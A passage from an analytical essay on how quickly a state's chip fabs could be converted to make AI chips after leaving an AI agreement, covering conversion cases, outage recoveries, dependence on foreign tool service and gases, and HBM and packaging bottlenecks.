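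Huawei is the nearest real example. Its Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI processors are both made on the 7 nm-class process at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). *Exclusive-AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production* (Potkin and Zhu, February 2024) reported that one facility was making both, according to three people familiar with the matter. Demand for AI chips had grown so much that Huawei gave them priority and slowed production of its Mate 60 phones.

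This confirms that one plant can move capacity from phones to AI, and that a company will do it when AI chips are valuable enough. But it doesn't show how long a conversion takes, because Potkin and Zhu's sources did not say when the arrangement began. The Ascend chip was also already in production, so Huawei had the masks and a working recipe for it. The case is therefore closer to a fab under a quota raising its share of AI chips than to a phone-chip fab making its first AI chip. Two of the sources also said low yield was holding back output, so even a quick switch may not have produced many chips.

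### Moving to a neighbouring node

If an agreement allowed a state to make 14 nm chips but nothing more advanced, the state would still have most of the tools for 7 nm. According to CSIS, nearly all the equipment for chips at 10 nm and below also works for 14 nm and above, and industry sources told CSIS that the reuse rate is sometimes higher than 90 per cent.

A second fab nearby may supply some of the rest. Patel and colleagues describe an automated overhead track that carries wafers between two SMIC buildings. One makes advanced chips and is under American sanctions, while the other runs older processes and can import tools that the first cannot. Inspectors who assessed two such buildings separately would underestimate what the state could do with both.

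Developing the recipe takes much longer than installing the tools. SMIC had been working on the process for Huawei's phone chip since at least early 2020, and the phone went on sale about three and a half years later, on 29 August 2023. SMIC was selling a simpler 7 nm chip, for mining cryptocurrency, by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. CSIS thinks that in 2021 SMIC lacked experience in running its machines and did not necessarily need more of them. Later progress was also slow. Some reports had expected Huawei to move to 5 nm in 2024, but its new phone that year again had a 7 nm processor, according to a teardown by the research firm TechInsights reported in Fortune (2024).

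SMIC was learning to make 7 nm chips for the first time, with help from foreign advisers but under export controls. A state that had run a 7 nm line before the agreement would still have its records and perhaps many of its engineers, so it might get back to 7 nm much faster than SMIC first reached it. The North Koreans had that advantage because they had tested their reprocessing plant in 1990, four years before the freeze. For a neighbouring node, then, a state's previous experience making the chips probably matters more than whether its fab has kept running.

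### Converting a memory fab

Memory chips and logic chips need different processes, so a fab that makes one cannot simply switch to the other. A fab in Lehi, Utah, made this switch between 2021 and 2022. In March 2021 its owner, Micron, said it would stop making 3D XPoint memory and sell the site. Texas Instruments agreed to buy it for $900 million, and the sale closed on 22 October 2021, according to Micron (2021).

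The new owner, Texas Instruments, brought in its own processes for analog chips and embedded processors, starting at 65 nm and 45 nm. Its *TI’s latest 300-millimeter wafer fab in Lehi, Utah, begins production* (2022) announced the start of production on 6 December 2022, thirteen and a half months after the sale. KSL's *Texas Instruments' multibillion-dollar microchip plant now open in Utah* reports that the renovation took a year and that each wafer takes around 12 weeks to make. If production began with blank wafers, the first finished ones came out around the end of February 2023, sixteen months after the sale. That fits the forecast in Texas Instruments' *TI to acquire Micron 300-mm semiconductor factory* (2021) that first revenue would come in early 2023.

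Texas Instruments did not get a complete fab. Shen reported in *Micron to sell Lehi fab to Texas Instruments* that Micron sold some of the tools elsewhere and kept others, and that these and other assets were worth about $600 million. Texas Instruments got the clean rooms, seven miles of overhead track and the chance to hire the staff, all of whom received job offers. It was not in a great hurry either, and expected to pay about $75 million a quarter in 2022 for capacity it wasn't yet using. A government in the middle of a breakout would surely push harder, but it would also be aiming at a far more advanced node and need machines that a memory fab or an old 45 nm fab does not have.

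Sixteen months is about as long as the Yongbyon reactor needed to make a significant quantity of plutonium, not counting the time for cooling and reprocessing. The claim that fabs are faster therefore applies only to the few plants that run an advanced logic process or did so recently. Most of the world's chip factories don't qualify, however busy they are.

### Fabs that did stop

One way to estimate the value of continuous operation is to look at fabs that lost it. On 15 June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Toshiba Memory, now called Kioxia, made flash memory with Western Digital. The failure affected all five fabs on the site, and some had still not returned to normal two weeks later, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Nearly all the equipment was working normally by the end of July, about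 six and a half weeks after the failure, as Shilov reported in *Western Digital* (2019). Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory, which Shilov put at around half of its supply for a quarter.

Samsung's fab in Austin stopped during a winter storm in February 2021. The local utility asked large customers to shut down on 16 February so that it could supply homes, according to *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas Expected to Impact 1% to 2%* in Tom's Hardware. Kim reported in *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW* that Samsung had more than 90 per cent of its capacity back on 31 March, six weeks later, and said on 29 April that the plant was fully back to normal. The shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers.

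A fire on 19 March 2021 did more lasting damage to a Renesas fab at Naka in Japan. It began with an electrical failure and destroyed 23 machines, according to the business news site Verdict. Production resumed on 17 April but had reached only 88 per cent of its old level by the end of May, because the company was still replacing equipment. Renesas' *UPDATE 9 Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory Naka Factory Fire* gives 27 May as the delivery date of the last machine. Production returned to its old level on 24 June, fourteen weeks after the fire. Renesas did not expect shipments to recover until around the third week of July, because new wafers still had to go through the production line (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

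All of these fabs stopped without warning. NXP, which lost power, gas and water in the same Texas storm, says that in a planned stop its staff take about a week to idle a fab safely and two more weeks to restart it. After the storm, the work took much longer. Most staff could not return to the clean rooms until 27 February, twelve days after the shutdown, and they then had to test nearly 1,000 machines in each fab. Pipes had burst, and workers cut holes in the roof and used a crane to replace heavy air-handling units. In mid-March, workers were still checking that the buildings were safe.

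An agreement that shut fabs down would presumably do so carefully. If NXP's figures hold elsewhere, a fab that had been idle briefly could be running again in about two weeks. It would then need the same masks and months of processing as a phone-chip fab that had never stopped, because both have to make their AI chips from blank wafers. The running fab's two-week advantage would be short compared with a cycle time of 80 to 128 days plus packaging. If the idle fab had suffered damage like Naka's, which took fourteen weeks to repair, the delay would be about as long as the cycle time.

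Two weeks is a much smaller advantage than the argument seems to imply, but the gap would surely grow the longer a fab stood idle. Yongbyon's small reactor was running again within months of the end of an eight-year freeze, but none of these fabs had to restart after years idle. Their staff also stayed on the payroll and their suppliers wanted them back in business, whereas a state that had just broken an agreement might get no help from the toolmakers. If an agreement had kept some fabs running and others shut for eight years, it would be reasonable to expect the running ones to convert much sooner.

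### What the state would give up

North Korea lost nothing at home by restarting its reactor, and gained some heating. A state that converts a busy fab gives up the chips the fab was making. It may then run short of phones, cars and export revenue, which could deter it from converting the fab or make it stop partway.

Potkin and Zhu reported that Huawei's Mate 60 phone was constantly out of stock and that buyers complained of waiting a month or more. Chinese carmakers also delayed some of their leading models because of production problems with a Huawei driver-assistance computer, which contains an Ascend chip. But Huawei accepted these shortages and delays for the sake of its AI business, and it was still the top phone seller in China in the first two weeks of 2024.

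Huawei had survived much worse after the United States cut off most of its chip supply in 2020. Its revenue fell by 28.5 per cent in a year, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with 240 million in 2019. According to CSIS, Huawei sold most of its consumer phone business and a server business, and saved its stock of chips for network equipment and its most expensive phones. Huawei did not choose this loss, and a government would have to answer to more voters or officials than a company does, but Huawei is still an example of an organisation that put its strategic products first when chips were scarce and survived.

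The cost of stopping a fab is also modest for a state. Samsung estimated that its Austin stoppage cost 300 to 400 billion won, or up to about $360 million, according to Kim's *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (2021). NXP expected to lose about $100 million in revenue from its own stoppage, according to Reuters (2021). China has spent more than $100 billion to become self-sufficient in chips, according to CSIS. A full conversion would last longer than these stoppages and cost more, but a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its security is unlikely to give up over a few billion dollars.

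The losses would also be uneven. Most chips for cars and industrial machines come from older processes, between about 40 and 250 nm, according to EmbeddedRelated. A state has no reason to convert those fabs, since they can't make AI processors. The losses would affect phones and computers most. A state whose advanced fabs mainly serve foreign customers would also lose export revenue, though if other governments imposed sanctions over its withdrawal, it would lose much of that revenue anyway. It could also convert only part of a plant, since a tenth of the model fab's output is still 5,000 wafers a month.

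The shortages would also come late. After an operator starts its last phone wafers, those already on the line keep coming out for a full cycle time, and chip companies usually store some finished dies. Shops might not run short of phones until three or four months after the switch, by which time the first AI wafers would already be leaving the fab.

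## The case that a fab would be slower because it depends on foreign service and supplies

The estimate that a converted fab could produce its first AI chips in four to six months assumes that its suppliers keep delivering and its toolmakers keep sending engineers. By contrast, North Korea was able to restart Yongbyon in 2003 with its own plant and fuel.

No state could run an advanced fab without foreign service and supplies. According to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, the supply chain for advanced chips has more than 1,000 steps spread over many countries. Khan judged that bringing the whole chain home would be extremely difficult and expensive for any country, including the United States. If a state broke an AI agreement, the governments still in it could therefore slow its fabs by cutting off service and deliveries, an option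 they never had against North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site. If they did this on the day of withdrawal, the fab would have only its stored supplies to run on, and it would do far worse than the North Korean restart would suggest.

### What field service does for a scanner

The debate about cutting off field service has centred on scanners, the lithography machines in advanced fabs. China's advanced fabs use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, puts ASML's share of the market for these scanners at 98.7 per cent. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that more than 300 ASML machines run in Chinese fabs. An immersion scanner can print features of the 28 nm class in one exposure. To reach 7 nm, the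 fab exposes the same layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that such a machine has very little room for error. The timing of its light pulses can vary by no more than a few trillionths of a second. It must also keep the wafer and the mask within a few nanometres of their intended positions while accelerating them very hard.

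Heavy use ages the light source, degrades the optics, and causes the moving stages and their sensors to drift. Service engineers measure the drift, recalibrate the machine, replace worn parts and update the software.

An unserviced scanner would probably deteriorate gradually before it stopped. At first the layers of each chip would line up a little less well, and more dies would fail. Multiple patterning would suffer early, because several exposures of one layer have to line up with each other as well as with the layers below. The operator could run the scanner more slowly and check the wafers more often, which would save some dies but reduce the fab's output. Eventually a part would break, and if the fab had no spare, that scanner would sit idle and the wafers would queue for the others.

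Other chipmaking machines also depend on service from their manufacturers. Three American companies (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), ASML, and Tokyo Electron of Japan hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. McGuire puts their share of the tools that measure and inspect wafers at 100 per cent. If a fab's inspection machines failed, its engineers would have trouble finding out why yield was falling.

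### How long scanners would last without it

*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the most specific estimate. It says that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months, and that a cutoff would significantly degrade China's immersion scanners in a year. The six-month interval comes from one unnamed expert, and CNAS gives no calculation to support the one-year estimate. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, similarly expects yields to degrade within 12 to 18 months. McGuire gives no date but thinks China probably couldn't keep running the scanners at all without ASML.

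Nobody has tested these forecasts. In August 2024 the Dutch government was reportedly about to let some of ASML's service licences lapse at the end of the year, and Tom's Hardware warned in *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* that the machines might be inoperable by 2025. But the service continued. Earlier in 2024, ASML's chief executive had said the company could still service everything it had sold in China, though without American content for a limited number of systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. When McGuire testified in November 2025, allied toolmakers still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei.

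Most opponents of a service ban are concerned with its long-term effects. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that limits on immersion technology might slow China but would not stop it from building its own equipment (The Vanguard USA, *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks that forcing out ASML's engineers would give Chinese scanner projects "a huge shot in the arm" (CNA, *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*). Neither denies that the existing machines would get worse in the meantime.

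Both camps have something at stake. CNAS and McGuire want governments to stop the servicing, as do Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) in *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, so they all have a reason to believe that a ban would work quickly. ASML has told investors that a full ban could cost it 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue. A year is a reasonable working figure, but there is very little evidence for it.

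Even if CNAS is right, a year would leave a state time to produce AI chips. A state that chose its own date would presumably withdraw just after a round of maintenance. A fab with a finished design would have its first AI wafers after three to four and a half months, before it missed its first maintenance visit. It would then keep producing, at a gradually falling rate, for the remaining seven and a half to nine months of the year. On this evidence, losing field service would limit how many chips the state could make in the long run but would hardly delay the first ones.

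A remote off switch would remove that grace period. Press reports have said that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The company monitors its EUV machines online, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*, and says it knows where all 340 it has made are. Its engineers also handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. But monitoring a machine is much easier than stopping it against the owner's will. A government that planned to leave an agreement could disconnect its scanners first, though it would lose remote diagnosis and have to check whether the machines still ran properly. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so a switch would affect only other countries.

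### What could run out sooner

A shortage of materials could stop a fab in weeks. Almost every chipmaking step uses up materials, so the operator needs enough of each to last the 80 to 128 days a 7 nm wafer spends on the line. If one irreplaceable gas runs out after a month, production will stop before any of the AI chips that the state started after withdrawing are finished.

The operator could avoid this by making fewer chips. Suppose the fab has one month's supply of everything at full output. If it cuts production to a tenth, and consumption falls in step, the stock lasts ten months, which is ample time to finish the first wafers. But the fab can still process only a month's worth of wafers in total, or 50,000 at the Berkeley researchers' model plant. In practice it would process fewer, because a fab uses some gases to keep its machines ready no matter how few wafers it processes.

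Photoresist is one of the harder materials for the state to stockpile. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the kind that immersion scanners use, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and Japanese companies dominate the rest. Khan lists advanced photoresists among the inputs that China could get only from the United States and its allies. Photoresist also ages, even in cold storage, and usually keeps for months rather than years. A state could collect enough for a first batch of chips, but it would have to keep replacing the stock.

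Blank wafers and neon are easier to stockpile. A handful of companies, mostly in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, make most of the world's wafers, but a sealed wafer keeps well. Neon, which is part of the gas mixture in a DUV light source, is inert and can be stored in a cylinder indefinitely. Masks should be even less of a problem in the short term. Khan counts advanced masks as another allied chokepoint, but a fab uses the same set for many wafers, and the state could order masks for its AI chips before it withdrew, if the inspectors didn't find out.

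Helium is the most problematic of the gases. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to the chipmaking supply* lists four uses for it in a fab: cooling EUV machines, cooling wafers during ion implantation, finding leaks in vacuum chambers, and carrying reactive chemicals. Helium has no good substitute in any of these uses. Suppliers usually ship helium as a very cold liquid, which slowly boils away, so a large reserve is hard to keep.

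### Two shortages of gas

On 2 March 2026, Iranian strikes shut down helium production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, removing about 30 per cent of the world's supply. South Korea had bought 64.7 per cent of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Taiwan was even more exposed. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that it got nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier.

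Helium prices rose by 40 to 100 per cent, and the chip industry began measuring its stocks in weeks. The consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the stoppage lasted more than about two weeks, distributors might have to move their cryogenic equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months whatever happened in Qatar. But SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, said it had other suppliers and enough in stock, and TSMC said it didn't expect a notable impact.

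By July the United States had become the largest source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026).

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had similarly caused a shortage of neon and helium in 2022. South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and ways to produce the gases at home. It was therefore somewhat better prepared for 2026, though it still relied heavily on Qatar.

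Both episodes suggest that big chipmakers can replace a lost supplier within months, and that their stocks and contracts can keep them supplied until then. But in both cases other countries were willing to sell. The United States had good reason to send helium to Taiwan when Qatar could not, but that reason would not apply to a state that had just broken an AI agreement. If the other producers also refused, that state would have to rely on its own helium. A complete embargo would also be a much bigger shock to one buyer than a 30 per cent cut in the world's supply.

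### When toolmakers withdrew

American export controls are closer to what a treaty breaker would face, because they are deliberate and target particular companies. In 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory company, on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to listed companies without a licence. Jinhua was the first Chinese chipmaker to lose access to American equipment this way, and McGuire says it nearly went out of business.

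The Jinhua case is the best evidence that a cut-off can stop a fab, but it applies most clearly to new fabs. Jinhua was still starting up its first plant and needed the toolmakers to install and tune its machines. A fab that has produced phone processors for years already has working machines and people who know them.

Later controls hit established fabs. Under rules that began in October 2022, the United States barred its citizens and companies from servicing any equipment at advanced fabs in China, and all the American toolmakers stopped their on-site and remote support there. The companies under full American controls included Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which makes flash memory, and SMIC, whose most advanced plant, SMIC South, has China's largest 7 nm production line.

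Neither SMIC South nor YMTC stopped. According to McGuire, SMIC South kept running, added capacity and improved its yields despite losing all American technology. YMTC was among the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. IO+ reports that by late 2026 YMTC and another memory maker, CXMT, had stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion.

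They could do this because the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers stayed. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not sell to, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. When one country withdraws, its allies may take over the business. Without output figures for SMIC South and YMTC, it is hard to say how much output they lost when the American engineers left, but they clearly lost less than Jinhua did. No established fab has yet lost all its foreign toolmakers at once.

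### Spare parts and other people's engineers

A state that did lose all of them would still have options. The Financial Times reports, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, that Chinese fabs have been fitting older ASML immersion scanners with new wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems, buying the parts through secondary channels and hiring independent engineers. This counts against the CNAS view that only ASML can provide the maintenance, because people who can replace a wafer stage can probably do much of the routine work too.

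Other evidence points to limits on what Chinese engineers can do. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that some had damaged an ASML scanner while taking it apart to copy it, and had to ask ASML for help. This report and the one about the upgrades both come from unnamed sources. Both could be true, since replacing a known part is easier than understanding the entire machine. An article in War on the Rocks says that some of the skill needed to run and maintain such machines at scale comes only from years of trial and error and long relationships with suppliers.

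A government in a hurry could put the lines that make AI chips first, sending its best engineers there and taking spare parts from stockpiled machines and from scanners in its older fabs. If 300 scanners each need a visit every six months, servicing them all takes about 600 visits a year, which is a lot for engineers who are new to the work. CNAS expects China to have to choose between maintaining old tools and developing new ones, because it has few top lithography engineers. In the first year of a breakout, China would readily choose maintenance.

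### Chinese scanners

If China could make its own scanners, the threat to withdraw ASML's would be much weaker. Claims about when this might happen differ by more than a decade.

| Machine | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | A Shanghai company begins production, according to sources of The Information and Reuters | About 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 |
| Immersion DUV | Production on a commercial scale, in a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project | Mid-2030s |
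| Immersion DUV | First viable home-made machine capable of 7 nm, in James's article | By 2038 |
| EUV | Working chips from a Chinese prototype, official target | 2028 |
| EUV | The same, according to people close to the project | 2030 |
| EUV | Technology at the level of ASML's most advanced machines, according to ASML's chief executive in 2024 | 10 to 15 years later |

The reports on immersion scanners conflict less than the dates suggest, because a company can deliver five machines in 2026 and still be years away from producing reliable ones in large numbers. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has taken in teams from two earlier Chinese lithography firms, a source told Reuters. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports that, according to the same source, the company's machine needed more testing and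 was far from matching ASML's. Triolo told CNA that delivering a machine is different from qualifying it for continuous production, and that running one around the clock for a year is very difficult. William Beavington, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, added that earlier reports of Chinese progress in immersion scanners had turned out to be false.

Planned production is also small. If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have made 25 scanners by the end of 2027, about a twelfth of the number of ASML machines already in China. Chinese companies bought 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024. If the new machines worked, they would help somewhat on a single production line, but they couldn't replace all the ASML machines.

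China's EUV prototype is further from use. According to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, and it can generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The team used parts from old ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon scanners, some of which they bought at auction. About 100 young engineers take components apart and rebuild them while cameras record the work. Mirrors remain a particular problem because China's best optics institute is still behind Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML.

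CNAS is sceptical of the project and says Beijing has often exaggerated its progress in chip equipment. Still, the prototype was built years earlier than ASML's chief executive expected. Dismantling and rebuilding scanners is also useful practice for a cut-off, even if the prototype never makes a chip.

China has made faster progress with other kinds of equipment. Bernstein Research estimates that China met 21 per cent of its demand for wafer-fabrication equipment in 2025, up from 16 per cent the year before. The estimate was 27 per cent for machines that deposit material and 31 per cent for those that etch with plasma. McGuire thought in 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably do no better than 90 nm, a process that first went on sale in 2004. Scanners are a large part of the reason for that limit.

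China would depend on the foreign machines it already has for a breakout in the next few years, but it might not by the late 2030s. If an agreement lasted that long, its members would have to monitor the companies that make chip equipment as well as the fabs. Otherwise, they could lose their power to slow a breakout even if everyone followed the rules.

### Whether the suppliers would stop, and for whom

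The argument assumes that the other governments would act together and quickly, but the record is discouraging. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chip equipment in China, under threat of the US imposing them unilaterally. A House committee approved a narrower version in April 2026, but by November the Dutch government had formally rejected the proposal, objecting to the loss of sovereignty and the expected harm to its trade with China.

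China has also made it riskier for foreign companies to leave. In 2026 it adopted decrees threatening heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). If the Dutch government hesitated for a few months after a withdrawal, the first AI wafers might be finished before ASML's engineers went home.

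An open breach of an AI treaty would be a much stronger reason to cut off service and supplies than American worries about Chinese competition. The parties could also agree in advance that both would stop automatically if a member withdrew. That would help more than making the machines more dependent on their makers, because the debate in 2026 is mostly about whether to stop service at all.

How much a cut-off would hurt depends on the country. China gets nearly all its advanced scanners and immersion photoresist from abroad, and both would be hard to replace, but it has also prepared more than any other country. Its fabs have worked without American service since 2022, have spare scanners, and have trained people to take scanners apart. China also produces some helium and has already shown that it will keep that supply at home. It could probably make a first batch of AI chips from its own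 stocks, but keeping a large fab running for years would be much harder.

Taiwan has far better fabs than China, but they would be far more vulnerable to losing foreign service and supplies. Its most advanced lines use EUV machines, which ASML monitors and helps maintain, and which need helium for cooling. Taiwan imports nearly all its helium, and it avoided a shortage in 2026 partly because the United States was willing to help. If Taiwan broke the agreement, its output could fall sooner than China's, though from a much higher level.

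South Korea has many of the same weaknesses. Besides depending on foreign helium, it bought 90 per cent of its imported bromine from Israel, and in March 2026 its government began to review 14 materials and types of equipment that came largely from the Middle East. But it has more to bargain with, because its companies make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a government that cut off South Korean fabs would risk the supply of memory for its own AI chips.

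The United States would be the hardest country to cut off. It is home to three of the five big toolmakers and has its own helium. It would still need photoresist from Japan and EUV machines from the Netherlands, which contain German optics. But McGuire points out that the advanced tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain components that only American firms make. If the Dutch withdrew ASML's engineers from American fabs, Washington could block exports of the parts ASML needs to build its machines, which would also hurt ASML's other customers.

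## The case that a fab would be slower because wafers are not yet computing power

After a few months, a converted fab the size of the Berkeley researchers' model plant could produce 50,000 AI wafers a month. But those wafers couldn't run an AI model until other companies had turned them into finished chips and working servers. Some of this work depends on factories that are scarcer than logic fabs. A government that estimated a rival's breakout time by counting wafers could therefore greatly underestimate it.

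### From the fab to a running cluster

Testing starts while the dies are still on the wafer. Fine probes touch each die's contacts to identify the working ones, so that the packager doesn't attach expensive memory to a faulty processor. The packager later mounts the good dies and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The processor and its memory need thousands of connections, far more than a circuit board could fit into the same space. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS and controls essentially all the capacity for it, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

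HBM takes longer to make than the processor. Its makers stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die and run electrical connections vertically through them. I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* reports TrendForce's estimate that HBM production takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging. A 7 nm processor wafer spends 80 to 128 days in the fab. If a state started both on the day it withdrew, the processors would be finished first, and the state would have to wait for the memory.

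Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, while the Semiconductor Industry Association's figure is six weeks. The finished chips then go into servers, and the servers into racks. At Colossus, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024). The site took about four months to build, the fastest time for a large AI data centre in the Epoch AI figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

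The table gives the time for each step. The figure for servers is a rough assumption.

| Step | Time | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and cutting the wafer | Days, plus any wait for packaging | Chipmakers and packaging companies |
| Making HBM | More than 6 months, alongside the processor | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT and XMC in China |
| Packaging and final testing | About 8 weeks | TSMC; JCET, Tongfu and Huatian in China |
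| Building servers | A few weeks | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn |
| Installing and networking them | 19 days at the fastest | Nvidia and Huawei for network equipment |
| Building, power and cooling | About 4 months at the fastest, alongside the chips | Construction and power companies |

Even a complete cluster may not work well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend AI processors, Huawei sent engineers to help. They couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

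### The scarcest part sets the rate

The number of finished chips depends on whichever input runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (chips the packaging lines can handle)

If HBM is the smallest of the three, doubling the output of the logic fab adds nothing except a pile of unused dies.

Logic dies have been the most plentiful input to AI chips. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, by value, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. Much of the remaining logic went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. If TSMC had switched all its phone wafers to AI processors that year, most of the new dies would have sat in storage. By the end of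 2025 memory made up 63 per cent of the four companies' spending on chip components, and logic dies 13 to 14 per cent, Epoch AI calculates.

Packaging capacity can grow fairly fast. CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. HBM supply is harder to expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* forecasts that the HBM shortage will last through 2027, with all three big suppliers effectively sold out. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

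A memory maker can convert ordinary memory lines to make HBM, but it needs extra tools for the vertical connections, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* calls these tools the main bottleneck. It then has to learn to use them well. TrendForce (2024) reports that even established suppliers needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields on earlier versions of HBM. For a state with no HBM production, installing the tools, learning the process and making the first large batch could easily take more than a year.

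### Huawei's processors and their memory

China already has far more logic capacity than HBM. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, when Chinese production was only beginning. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC made only Ascend dies, it could produce tens of millions a year. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 2 million is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Without the memory limit, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million.

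Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That total is much more than Chinese HBM could support, because most of the chips use other memory. The right-hand column breaks down Epoch AI's total, with each Ascend 950 counted as half an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably no HBM | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
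| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

If foreign HBM stopped coming and the reserves were gone, Huawei would have the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM and whatever it could make with ordinary memory. Before packaging losses, the model plant would start enough wafers for those 240,000 chips in six days. Each chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes a defect rate at which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone dies work. At that rate, the textbook yield model implies that about 35 per cent of the larger dies would work, enough for about 25 chips per wafer, so 240,000 chips need about 9,600 wafers. The AI wafers started during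 the other 359 days of the year would have no HBM to go with them.

These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, but the breakdown comes from Epoch AI's own model. To estimate the Chinese HBM, it treats SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers as year-end rates and allows five months from wafer start to finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the result by three quarters. Patel and colleagues give a fairly similar number, but they work for SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI infers its smuggling estimate from jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. It also notes that output would be lower if packaging or logic ran short before HBM.

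Even past output is uncertain. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* quotes several estimates for 2025, the lowest being the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI's figure is 800,000. For 2026, McGuire assumes 1 million chips in his main case and 2 million in a deliberately high one. None of these differences is large enough to close the gap between six days of wafers and a year of memory.

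The limit may ease within a few years, though. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM alone, and that its weak processors would start to matter more than memory supply. A breakout in the 2030s might not face an HBM shortage.

### Chips without HBM

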